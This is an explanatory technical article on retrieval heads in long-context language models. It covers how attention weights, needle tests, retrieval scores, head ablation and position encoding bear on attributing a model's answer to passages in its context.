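# Retrieval heads and attention-based context attribution in long-context language models

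## Attention heads, long contexts and what it means for a passage to drive an answer

Retrieval heads are components of a language model that find information in a long input and help copy it into the model's answer. Context attribution is the task of scoring each part of an input by how much it influenced a given statement by the model. Retrieval heads could help with this task because they assign numerical weights to the pieces of the input, and anyone who runs an open model can record those weights. If a head puts most of its weight on one sentence just as the model produces its answer, that sentence looks like the source of the answer, and researchers have been testing whether it is.

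Suppose a user gives a model a water company's 250-page report, about 75,000 words long, and asks when the reservoir closed. Page 212 contains the sentence "Inspectors found the crack in 2017, and the reservoir closed in 2019." The model answers "2019". The user wants to know which sentence drove that answer without reading the whole report.

Current models accept much longer texts than this. The limit is the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to while generating a response, including the response itself. This text is separate from the model's training data. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, according to The News' *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for tough technical tasks*. Buntz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6 targets research workflows with 1M-token context window*, puts a million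 tokens at roughly 750,000 words, so the water report would fill about a tenth of that window.

### From tokens to attention weights

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives "20" a probability of 0.9 and then gives "19" a probability of 0.8, the answer "2019" has a probability of 0.72.

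Most current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). In each layer, an attention step moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. Both steps add their results to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

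The attention step runs several attention heads in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer because they reasoned that a single head would average over too many things at once. For each token, a head multiplies the token's vector by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The query serves as a search term, the key as a label to match it against, and the value as the content the head can pass on.

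Suppose the model has produced "reservoir closed in" and is about to predict the next token. One head compares the query of "in" with the key of each token so far, "in" included. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The head divides each dot product by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$, and applies the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The attention weight on token $j$ is therefore

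$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_i \exp(q \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d_k})}$$

With made-up dot products of 4, 2 and 0, and keys of length 4, the calculation runs as follows.

| Token | Dot product | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reservoir | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| closed | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Later tokens get zero weight because the model sets their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the sum is (0.76, 0.33). Another learned matrix converts this sum into a full-length vector, which the head adds to the residual stream at "in".

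Attention weights sum to 1 however long the context is, so adding tokens reduces the weight on each existing one. If 100,000 tokens with a scaled score of 0 were added to the example, the weight on "reservoir" would fall from 0.67 to about 0.00007. A token would need a scaled score of about 11.5 to hold half of the attention in that context. A head that picks one sentence out of a long report therefore has to score that sentence's tokens far above the rest.

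A head selects positions to read from and writes information from them into the vector of the current token. Elhage and colleagues showed that these two operations are separable, so a head can put a large weight on a sentence and still write little that bears on the answer. For this reason, some researchers directly measure what a head writes.

Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might also make models easier to interpret, and showed examples of heads whose weights followed the grammar of a sentence. Using weights to identify an answer's sources is harder than those examples make it look. A model with 1,000 heads that processes the water report produces about 100 million attention weights for every token of its answer, and someone has to decide which of them matter. In the upper layers, the vector at each position also contains information that earlier heads added from other positions,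 so a head with a large weight on "crack" may be passing on information from a different page.

### Induction heads and the needle test

Before anyone looked for retrieval heads, Elhage and colleagues found a simpler copying pattern in two-layer toy transformers without feed-forward networks. They named the heads responsible induction heads. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. The pattern requires two heads in different layers, so the one-layer toy models had no induction heads. The first head copies information about each token into the next position. The second, which is the induction head itself, matches the current token against those copies, attends to the token that followed it last time, and raises the probability that this token comes next.

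In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) made the definition of an induction head testable. They gave models a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and if its output raised that token's logit. Because the sequences were random, a model could not have memorised them. In ordinary text, these heads repeat whole phrases. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they promote "sat on the mat".

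Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do more than copy text and, in looser forms that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most of a model's ability to predict better as its context grows. Across 34 transformers and more than 50,000 head ablations, they found that the heads form early in training, in the same short phase in which most of that ability appears. They noted that their evidence was causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) showed that, in a simplified transformer, the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the context length.

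In the water report, an induction head could help the model find the year. If the model begins its answer with "The reservoir closed in", a head that matches "closed in" attends to "2019". A head that matches only "in" could attend to either 2017 or 2019. If the model answers with just the year, there is no repeated phrase to match, so some other mechanism has to connect the question to page 212.

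The standard way to study that ability is the needle test (gkamradt, 2023, *Needle In A Haystack*), a simple check of whether a model can retrieve a fact from a long context. The experimenter inserts a short fact (the needle) into a long irrelevant text (the haystack), asks the model for the fact, and grades the answer. Repeating this with the needle at different depths, in texts of different lengths, gives a grid of scores. An early set of results, *LLM Context Length Testing*, covered GPT-4 at 15 depths and 15 lengths, up to 128,000 tokens, and Claude 2.1 at 35 depths and 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens. In the longest texts, GPT-4 began to miss needles placed between 10% and 50% of the way down. Claude 2.1 became steadily less accurate as the texts got longer.

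In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the needle-in-a-haystack test to study how models retrieve information from their context. Their best-known needle is a tip for visitors to San Francisco, who are advised to pick a sunny day and eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. They chose needles that were unrelated to the haystack and that the models could not supply from parametric knowledge, meaning what a model learned in training and can state without the context. A correct answer therefore had to come from the needle, and because the researchers knew where the needle was, they could check which heads attended to it. A few heads did so reliably. Wu and colleagues called these retrieval heads and identified them with a retrieval score based on how often a head attends to the very token that the model is producing.

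The plain needle test is now too easy to rank good models. In *NeedleChain* (2025), five models, including GPT-4o, scored almost perfectly on this test. Their accuracy began to fall when they had to use more than ten facts together, even in texts of about 500 tokens. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. Harder variants of the needle test still separate models. Buntz reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% with eight needles in a million tokens.

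For studying heads, the kind of retrieval tested is a bigger problem than the ceiling on scores. In the usual needle test, the answer repeats the needle's words. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, call this literal retrieval and contrast it with cases where the model must work out an answer whose words are absent from the relevant passage. For example, a user who asked which decade the reservoir closed in would want "the 2010s", which does not appear on page 212.

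### Causing an answer and supporting it

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) formally defines context attribution. It divides the context into sources, which may be documents, paragraphs, sentences or single words. An attribution method takes the sources, the question, the model and its response, and gives each source a score for its importance to the response. The definition does not specify what "importance" means, and the term could mean two quite different things.

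In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguished corroborative attribution, which identifies the sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused the model to produce it. They chiefly considered training data as the cause, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues later applied the terms to the model's context.

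Suppose the model misreads the sentence on page 212 and answers that the reservoir closed in 2017. The sentence caused that answer, since the model got the year from it, but it does not support the answer. Worledge and colleagues describe a test for support, taken from earlier work on citations, in which one adds "according to the source" to the front of a statement and checks whether the result is true. The statement "According to the report, the reservoir closed in 2017" is false, so a corroborative method that works properly would return nothing. A contributive method would return the sentence on page 212, and a user who looked it up would see the mistake.

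A sentence can also support an answer without causing it. If the closure was famous enough for the model to have learned the date in training, the model might answer "2019" without using the report. The sentence on page 212 would still support the answer, but a contributive method should give every sentence a score near zero.

Worledge and colleagues give both kinds of attribution the same formal structure. An evaluator scores each pair of a statement and a source, and the attribution consists of the pairs that reach a chosen cutoff. For corroboration, the score can measure whether the source entails the statement, which a person can judge without running the model. For contribution, the score has to depend on the model, since the same report might drive one model's answer and have no effect on another's. Human labels of the right evidence therefore measure corroboration. They match the passages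 that caused an answer only to the extent that models take their answers from the passages people would cite.

### Changing the model and changing the input

Causal claims need to be tested by intervention, and researchers use two kinds that are easy to confuse. In head ablation, they keep the input fixed and disable chosen heads in the model, or replace the heads' activity with an average, to see what the model can no longer do. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers set the output of every induction head to zero in models that had been predicting artificial sequences well. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, and one with 3 billion stayed above chance but did much worse. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little or no effect, so the damage came from losing the induction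 heads in particular.

In passage removal, researchers leave the model unchanged, delete or mask part of the context, and measure how the probability of the original answer changes. Suppose that deleting the sentence on page 212 cuts the probability of "2019" from 0.72 to 0.05, while deleting a sentence about staff pensions leaves it at 0.72. Of the two, only the first drove the answer. The procedure works equally well for the mistaken answer "2017", because it measures the effect on the model's original answer, whether true or false. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call such a deletion a context ablation, which is one reason people confuse the two methods.

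Finding both the passage and the heads that an answer depends on requires both experiments. A head whose removal ruins the answer about the reservoir may be just as necessary for every other question about the report, so head ablation alone does not show that the answer depends on page 212. Passage removal does show this, but it does not show which heads carried the year into the answer.

Much of the appeal of attention weights as a guide to sources is that the model already computes them while answering, whereas each test that removes a passage requires another run over a long text. Researchers have disputed for years whether these weights explain what a model does. The evidence comes from observing where heads attend, switching heads off, measuring their outputs, removing passages, planting passages whose effect is known in advance, and comparing the passages that attention picks out with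 those that people have labelled as evidence.

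## Finding copying heads by watching where they attend

In a needle test, researchers can compare each token the model outputs with the context token that each head attends to most at that step. If a head repeatedly attends most to the token the model is about to output, the head may be copying that token from the context. The retrieval score of Wu and colleagues measures how often this happens, and many later studies use or adapt it.

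### The retrieval score

The researchers run a needle test in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. At each step they record the output token and every head's attention weights. A head copies a token if it meets two conditions:

1. The output token is one of the needle's tokens.
2. The position with the head's largest attention weight lies inside the needle and holds that same token.

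If $k$ is the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copies, then

$$\text{retrieval score of head } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

The version that Wu and colleagues published at ICLR 2025 writes the numerator as $|g_h|$. The two formulas are equal because the conditions already restrict $g_h$ to tokens from the needle.

Suppose the needle is "eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day", every word is one token, and the model repeats the needle perfectly. For one invented head, the ten steps might go as follows.

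| Output token | Token with the head's largest weight | Copy? |
|---|---|---|
| eat | "eat" in the needle | Yes |
| a | "sandwich" in the needle | No |
| sandwich | "sandwich" in the needle | Yes |
| in | "in" elsewhere in the haystack | No |
| Dolores | "Dolores" in the needle | Yes |
| Park | "Park" in the needle | Yes |
| on | the first token of the whole text | No |
| a | the first "a" in the needle | Yes |
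| sunny | "sunny" in the needle | Yes |
| day | "day" in the needle | Yes |

The head copies seven tokens out of ten, so its score is 0.7. It gets no credit at the second step because it attended to the needle one word too far along. It does get credit for the second "a", even though it attended to the first one, because the conditions compare words, not positions within the needle. The denominator is the length of the needle, so if the model had stopped after "eat a sandwich", no head could have scored more than 0.3.

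Wu and colleagues tested three combinations of question, needle and haystack at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the needle placed at 10 depths, for about 600 tests per model. A head's final score is its average over these tests, and a head scoring above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head. The ranking of the top heads in one Llama-2 model fluctuated at first and then settled as the tests accumulated. In Mistral 7B, using 100 needles instead of 10 did not change which heads the method found.

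### How many heads copy

Wu and colleagues applied the method to 11 models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. One was a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward networks for each token, and the others had 6 to 34 billion parameters. In every model, a small minority of the attention heads were retrieval heads.

| Average retrieval score | Share of a model's heads |
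|---|---|
| 0 | 45–73% |
| Between 0 and 0.1 | 25–52% |
| Above 0.1 (retrieval heads) | 3–6% |
| Above 0.5 | 0.1–0.8% |

The last row comes from the ICLR version. A caption in the 2024 version put the share of heads scoring above 0.5 at no more than 5%. The ICLR caption lowers that limit to 1%, but also gives 3.2% as the share for one Llama-2 model. That figure looks like the share scoring above 0.1.

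Heads that behave quite differently can have similar scores near the threshold. One head might copy a single token out of ten in every test, while another might copy the whole needle in 60 tests out of 600 and nothing in the rest. Both average 0.1. To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues also measured activation frequency, the share of tests in which a head copies at least one token. It would be 1 for the first head and 0.1 for the second.

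In Llama-2-7B-80K, a Llama-2 model with further training on long texts, 12 heads had an activation frequency of 1, compared with 36 in Yi-6B-200K. Weaker heads responded only to some contexts or some parts of a needle. For example, some copied only "eating a sandwich" and others only "in Dolores Park". Tracing an answer to its source using only a few of the strongest heads could therefore miss part of what the model retrieved.

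Wu and colleagues also looked at what the heads did when a model failed without any interference. When the model made up an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first tokens of the input. These positions often act as attention sinks, which receive a lot of attention weight but contribute little to the output. When the model instead extracted an irrelevant fact from the haystack, the heads were active but attended to the wrong section. This second kind of failure is encouraging for attribution, because a user who followed the heads would reach the passage the wrong answer came from.

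### Persistence through further training

Developers often train a base model further, for example to follow instructions or handle longer texts. Wu and colleagues compared the scores of all heads before and after such training. The correlation was 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and its long-context variant, 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral. Llama-2-7B was trained on texts of at most 4,000 tokens, but it already had most of the heads that its long-context variant uses at 80,000 tokens.

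The correlations between families ranged from −0.02 to 0.04. Wu and colleagues attribute this to different pretraining, but even two models trained separately with the same recipe would not be expected to have their retrieval heads at the same index numbers. The heads in a layer have no natural order, and shuffling them consistently would leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Two families could therefore have very similar heads in different places and still show low correlations.

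A larger model shows the same persistence. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, which has 80 billion parameters, while its context window grew from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens over 200 billion tokens of training. They compared the 30 highest-scoring heads at successive checkpoints. Over the first 20 billion tokens, 24 of the 30 stayed on the list, and at each later step 28 or 29 did. The heads' scores rose during training and more heads crossed the threshold, so training seems mainly to have strengthened heads that were already copying. However, small changes between checkpoints can add up, and the published overlaps guarantee only that at least 17 of the original 30 heads were still on the list at the end.

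Liang and colleagues propose monitoring training with these scores, because the scores rose along with the model's results on long-context benchmarks. The average score of the original retrieval heads correlated with results on one benchmark at 0.90 and on another at 0.62, but the second correlation was not statistically significant. Both figures come from a handful of checkpoints in one training run. Almost anything that improves with training would correlate with benchmark results across those checkpoints, so the figures do not show that better retrieval heads caused the improvement.

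How the heads first arise is less clear. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) examined 45 pretraining checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2. It used a simpler detector, which credits a head whenever its largest attention weight falls anywhere on the needle just before the model answers. The number of retrieval heads stayed near 100 for the first 2 trillion tokens, then climbed steeply to between 300 and 449. Induction heads, by contrast, appear early in training. However, the late jump comes from a single run. The finished OLMo-2 model also had only 81 to 95 retrieval heads in Bayram's other analyses, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau of 300 or more.

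### Changes from one token to the next

An average over 600 tests doesn't show what happens within a single answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the two copying conditions separately at each output token, scoring a head 1 if it copied that token and 0 if it did not. Their needle was a "magic word", a long random string that no model could have seen in training.

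| Model | Heads in total | Average number copying each token | Heads that copied at least once | Overlap between adjacent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | 0.51 |

The overlap in the last column is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. If 13 heads copy one token and 13 copy the next, an overlap of 0.28 means roughly 6 heads copy both. The active heads therefore change considerably from token to token.

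Lin and colleagues go further and argue that a fixed list of retrieval heads misses most of this activity. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between the active heads and the heads with the best average scores was 0.35 for the top 20, 0.21 for the top 50 and 0.12 for the top 100. They take this as a sign that even a long list leaves out most active heads.

A fixed list of 100 heads catches nearly all the copying, and the overlap is low because most heads on the list are inactive at any given token. If 13 heads are active and all of them are on the list, the overlap is 13 divided by 100, or 0.13. The measured value of 0.124 is close to that maximum and implies that about 12 of the 13 active heads were on the list. For the other four models, the same calculation shows that at least 89% of the active heads were on a list of 100.

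Lin and colleagues also tested whether the active heads matter. For each token, they ran the model once, noted which heads copied, discarded the token, masked those heads and generated the token again. In Llama-3.1-8B, this hurt needle retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads chosen from the fixed list or at random. When they masked 20 active heads in texts of 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 100% to zero, even though between 4.5 and 7 heads from the fixed top 20 began copying in their place. Part of the gap comes from the design, because some heads on the fixed list are idle at that token and masking an idle head removes little. The test shows that the heads copying a token are important for that token, but it is weaker evidence that they have an ability the other heads lack.

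The model's internal state partly predicts which heads will copy. Lin and colleagues compared the final-layer vector with the pattern of active heads and found a top correlation of 0.97 at the same token and 0.92 two tokens ahead. A small network trained on that vector identified the active heads with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.80 to 0.86.

For questions that require reasoning, they scored each head by its attention instead of by exact copying. The score is the head's attention on the facts needed for the answer, divided by its attention on the whole context excluding the attention sink and the most recent tokens. For example, a head that places 0.5 of its attention on the first token (the sink), 0.2 on recent tokens, 0.12 on the needed facts and 0.18 elsewhere scores 0.12 / 0.30, or 0.4. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require facts from several passages,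 the highest-scoring heads again changed as the answer progressed.

Lin and colleagues then used heads to choose text for the model to read, which is close to using them for attribution. They hid the context, used five heads to pick out positions in it, and showed the model only the text around those positions. When they predicted which five heads to use at each retrieval step, Llama-3.1-8B's answers had an F1 score of 0.56 for overlap with the correct answers, compared with 0.51 for five fixed heads and 0.38 for five fixed heads chosen at random. The predicted heads had a smaller advantage in three other models and did worse than fixed heads in Llama-3.2-3B (0.50 against 0.54).

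The benefit of choosing heads well also depended heavily on how many were used, and averaging over more heads almost eliminated it. When Lin and colleagues used ten heads to select the text for Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.39 for predicted heads, 0.38 for fixed heads and 0.38 for heads picked at random each time.

### Position encoding and the low-frequency dimensions

Whether a head can find a distant sentence depends partly on how the model represents position. Most open models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Since both vectors rotate, their dot product reflects the distance between the two tokens. If a head's vectors have $d$ entries, pair number $i$ rotates by

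$$\theta^{-2i/d}$$

radians per token, counting pairs from zero. The number $\theta$, called the base, is a setting that the developers choose.

The first pair rotates by one radian per token, so it completes a full turn in about six tokens. In a head with 128 entries and a base of 10,000, the last pair takes about 54,000 tokens to complete a full turn. Raising the base to 500,000 increases this to about 2.6 million. Developers commonly raise the base to extend a model's context, and Bayram asked whether doing so stops retrieval heads from forming.

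| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The number of retrieval heads did not fall as the base rose. Bayram acknowledges that the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the base, because the models also differ in training data, vocabulary and architecture. OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 have the same base, but one has nearly twice as many retrieval heads as the other.

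Bayram tested whether retrieval depends on the detected heads by setting their outputs to zero. The needle was a random five-character passphrase, which the unaltered models always found. OLMo-2 never found it with its 87 retrieval heads off, while Qwen2.5 still found it 58% of the time with 58 retrieval heads off. Turning off the same number of random heads had no effect in either model. The simple detector had therefore found heads that were necessary for this task in OLMo-2, but in Qwen2.5 other heads could apparently make up for some of the loss.

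In a finer version of the experiment, Bayram left the heads on and zeroed only some entries of their vectors, using the 30 highest-scoring heads of OLMo-2 and texts of 4,096 tokens. Zeroing the 16 slowest-rotating entries out of 128 cut accuracy from 100% to 88.5%, and zeroing the 32 slowest cut it to 17.5%. Zeroing 32 random entries left accuracy at 98%. Zeroing the 16 fastest entries did not lower accuracy, and neither did zeroing the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers. In Qwen2.5, zeroing the 16 slowest entries reduced accuracy to about 31%.

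Bayram's explanation is that slow entries encode long-range position, since they do not complete a turn within the text. But an entry that barely rotates may instead let a head match content regardless of distance. Models that Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained for a different purpose in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* support this second explanation. In the layers that can attend to the whole context, these models rotate only 64 entries per head, with a base of 100, and leave the others unrotated. Even the slowest rotating pair completes a turn in about 540 tokens, yet the models can retrieve facts from much longer texts, so retrieval over long distances does not seem to need slow rotation.

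### Fewer and wider heads

Tokui and colleagues tested whether a model retrieves better with many narrow heads or a few wide ones. A head's width is the length of its query and key vectors, which limits how finely the head can distinguish positions. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters from scratch and kept the total size of the attention layers constant, so doubling the width of the heads halved their number. They trained the models first on 100 billion tokens in texts of up to 4,096 tokens, then on 8 billion tokens in texts of up to 262,144 tokens.

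They tested the models on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks that includes eight variants of the needle test. The scores below, on a scale of 0 to 100, are averages over lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

| Head width | RULER, 0.6 billion parameters | RULER, 3 billion parameters | Retrieval heads, 0.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 7.0 of 96 (7%) |
| 256 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 8.3 of 48 (17%) |
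| 512 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 6.3 of 24 (26%) |

The widest heads did best at every text length. The smaller models' results are averages of three training runs and varied a good deal between runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 8 points. Each 3-billion-parameter model was trained only once. But head width made little difference on short multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense.

The retrieval-head counts use Wu and colleagues' threshold and cover only the layers with access to the whole context. The number of retrieval heads stayed roughly constant as the total number of heads fell, so their share rose from 7% to 26%. These models may need a certain number of copying heads, however many other heads they have. The 3–6% share that Wu and colleagues reported therefore applies to the models they tested, not to transformers in general.

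Wider heads could help by selecting positions better or by carrying more information from them. To separate these effects, Tokui and colleagues trained models in which the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, had a different width from the values, which hold what it passes on. A model with queries and keys of width 512 and values of width 128 scored 37.8. A model with the widths reversed scored 31.3, the same as one with a width of 128 for all three. In these models, choosing the right position seems to have been the harder part of retrieval.

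They also repeated the long-text training with the attention layers' main weight matrices frozen. The baseline was the models before this training, adjusted to handle long texts. Compared with that baseline, scores did not change for heads of width 128, but rose by 4.0 points for width 256 and 7.4 points for width 512. Training the matrices too added only about 2 points in each case. Much of the improvement therefore came from changes elsewhere in the model, which altered the vectors that the heads receive. The number of retrieval heads after training was about the same whether or not the matrices were frozen.

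### Limits of the retrieval score

The retrieval score uses only the position with the largest attention weight. A head that puts 0.35 of its attention on "2019" scores zero for that token if it puts 0.40 on the first token of the text, while a head that puts only 0.02 on "2019" gets full credit if it puts slightly less on everything else. The score does not reward a head for spreading attention over a whole sentence, though that may be a sensible way to read the sentence.

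Requiring an exact match also excludes non-literal retrieval, so a head earns no point for attending to "2019" when the answer is "the 2010s". *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) warns that copying behaviour may be a poor guide to tasks beyond literal matching, and Gema and colleagues designed a different score to find the heads that exact matching misses. Wu and colleagues report that the heads they found are also active when a model paraphrases or reasons, but their method could find only heads that copy literally at least some of the time.

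Which heads count as retrieval heads also depends on the researcher's choices. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) treats the threshold as an adjustable setting, and there is no natural gap at 0.1 between heads that retrieve and heads that do not. *DySCO* (2026) notes that researchers identify retrieval heads by several criteria, including how much attention flows from the question to the context.

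Different criteria can select quite different heads. Bayram compared the simple detector with a stricter one that measures attention from the answer's tokens back to the needle. When both selected the same number of heads, about 64% of the selected heads were the same in OLMo-2 and only 36% in Qwen2.5. The choice of detector also changed the outcome of an experiment on Mistral-7B. When Bayram zeroed slow-rotating entries in half of the heads found by the simple detector, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, but the same change in comparison heads, which should have been harmless, did more damage. With heads from the stricter detector, accuracy fell to zero, and changing the comparison heads had no effect. The simple detector had evidently missed many of the heads that mattered.

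Even a perfect record of attention would not show what caused an answer. A head may write little from the word it attends to, or may attend to that word only because earlier layers have already selected it, so that the attention is a result of the answer and not its cause. Sharper attention also doesn't guarantee better retrieval. Tokui and colleagues found that heads of width 256 and 512 concentrated their attention about equally, although the models with wider heads retrieved more accurately. Distinguishing these cases requires interventions. Wu and colleagues found that masking their top-scoring heads damaged needle retrieval much more than masking random ones.

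## Testing retrieval heads by switching them off or strengthening them

To test whether models need their retrieval heads, Wu and colleagues masked increasing numbers of the highest-scoring heads and ran the needle test again. As a control, they masked equal numbers of randomly chosen heads. They used new needle tests so that a head could not look important merely because of a quirk in the tests used to score it.

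In Llama-2-7B-80K, needle accuracy was 63.6% with the top 20 retrieval heads masked, compared with 94.7% with 20 random heads masked. Masking the top 50, about 5% of all heads, brought scores below 50 in all three models tested (the Llama model, Yi-6B-200K and Mixtral), while masking random heads lowered scores far less. The same contrast appeared in Jamba, which combines attention with state-space layers that compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory.

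Besides the inventions and wrong extractions that also occur in unmasked models, Wu and colleagues found a third type of error, incomplete retrieval.

| Error | Example | Where the retrieval heads attended |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete retrieval | The answer mentions Dolores Park but leaves out the sandwich | Only part of the needle |
| Invention | The answer recommends the Golden Gate Bridge | Mostly the first tokens of the input |
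| Wrong extraction | The answer repeats an irrelevant fact from the haystack | The wrong section of the haystack |

Incomplete answers appeared first, typically once the heads with scores above 0.4 were masked. Invented answers became more common as more heads were masked. This order fits the earlier finding that many weaker heads copy only certain phrases, so they can still retrieve parts of the needle when the strongest heads are masked.

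### News questions, step-by-step reasoning and memory

Needle tests are artificial, so Wu and colleagues also masked heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 while it worked on other tasks. In one, the model answered questions that GPT-4 had written about paragraphs from recent news articles, which the model was unlikely to know already. They also used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They tested the model on each with step-by-step reasoning and with the answer alone.

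| Task | No masking | Top 50 retrieval heads masked | Top 100 masked | 50 random heads masked | 100 random masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News questions (F1) | 55.7 | 47.5 | 32.3 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K, step by step (%) | 45.1 | 22.1 | 2.0 | 34.4 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K, answer only (%) | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| MMLU, step by step (%) | 43.6 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 29.3 |
| MMLU, answer only (%) | 57.0 | 57.2 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.2 |

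The news questions give the clearest result. Masking random heads made almost no difference, while masking retrieval heads lowered the score by 9.2 and 23.1 points relative to that control. The answer-only MMLU scores hardly changed, as expected if the model answers such questions from parametric knowledge. The answer-only GSM8K scores also hardly changed, but this is uninformative because the intact model solved only 2.5% of the problems, so its score could hardly fall.

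Masking retrieval heads badly hurt step-by-step reasoning, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model's need to look back at the question and at earlier steps. In one problem, a shopper buys three pairs each of shorts, pants and shoes, and the model with 100 retrieval heads masked left the shoes out of the total. But it also multiplied $16.50 by three and got $59.10, which is an arithmetic error rather than a reading error. Masking 100 random heads, about a tenth of the total, also more than halved the GSM8K score, so some of the damage to reasoning comes from removing that many heads of any kind.

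Masking many retrieval heads can harm fluency as well as factual accuracy. Wu and colleagues argue that fluency stays intact, since the impaired model still writes sentences such as "go to the beach". But when they masked 100 retrieval heads, the most they tested, and asked about an invented desert that the prompt described, the model wrote about gnomes and ended with sand being "a key to D Vixen". With 100 random heads masked, it listed the right facts.

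### Damage across tasks and across models

If each kind of question had its own retrieval heads, knowing which heads an answer needed would narrow down what the model was looking for. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested whether heads are specialized in this way, using three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and eight fact-extraction tasks built from 10-K filings, the annual reports that US public companies submit to their regulator. For each model and task, they ranked heads by a query-focused score, which reflects how much attention flows from the question to the relevant text. They then ablated the top heads for each task and measured accuracy on all eight tasks, giving 64 pairings of source and target task per model.

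Within a model, switching off heads that ranked highly for one kind of fact also hurt retrieval of other kinds, so the eight tasks seem to rely on many of the same heads.

Results carried over less between models. How widely the damage spreads when one model loses its heads for a task, such as finding a company's auditor, is a poor guide to how widely it will spread when another model loses its heads for the same task. After allowing for the number of heads ablated, the breadth of damage in one model accounted for 2% to 15% of the variation in another (an $R^2$ of 0.02 to 0.15). Which tasks were fragile was more consistent across models. The accuracy a target task lost in one model accounted for 18% to 59% of the variation in another. A task may be fragile because of what it demands, such as copying a long number exactly, and that demand is the same whichever heads a model uses.

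Anand and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse with activation patching, which inserts activity recorded in one run of a model into another. Restoring the ablated heads' normal outputs recovered between a substantial share and nearly all of the answer's lost log-probability. Patching low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads from the same layers did not have this effect. The result ties the loss to the outputs of the chosen heads, though some recovery is guaranteed because putting back everything the ablation removed would necessarily restore the original answer.

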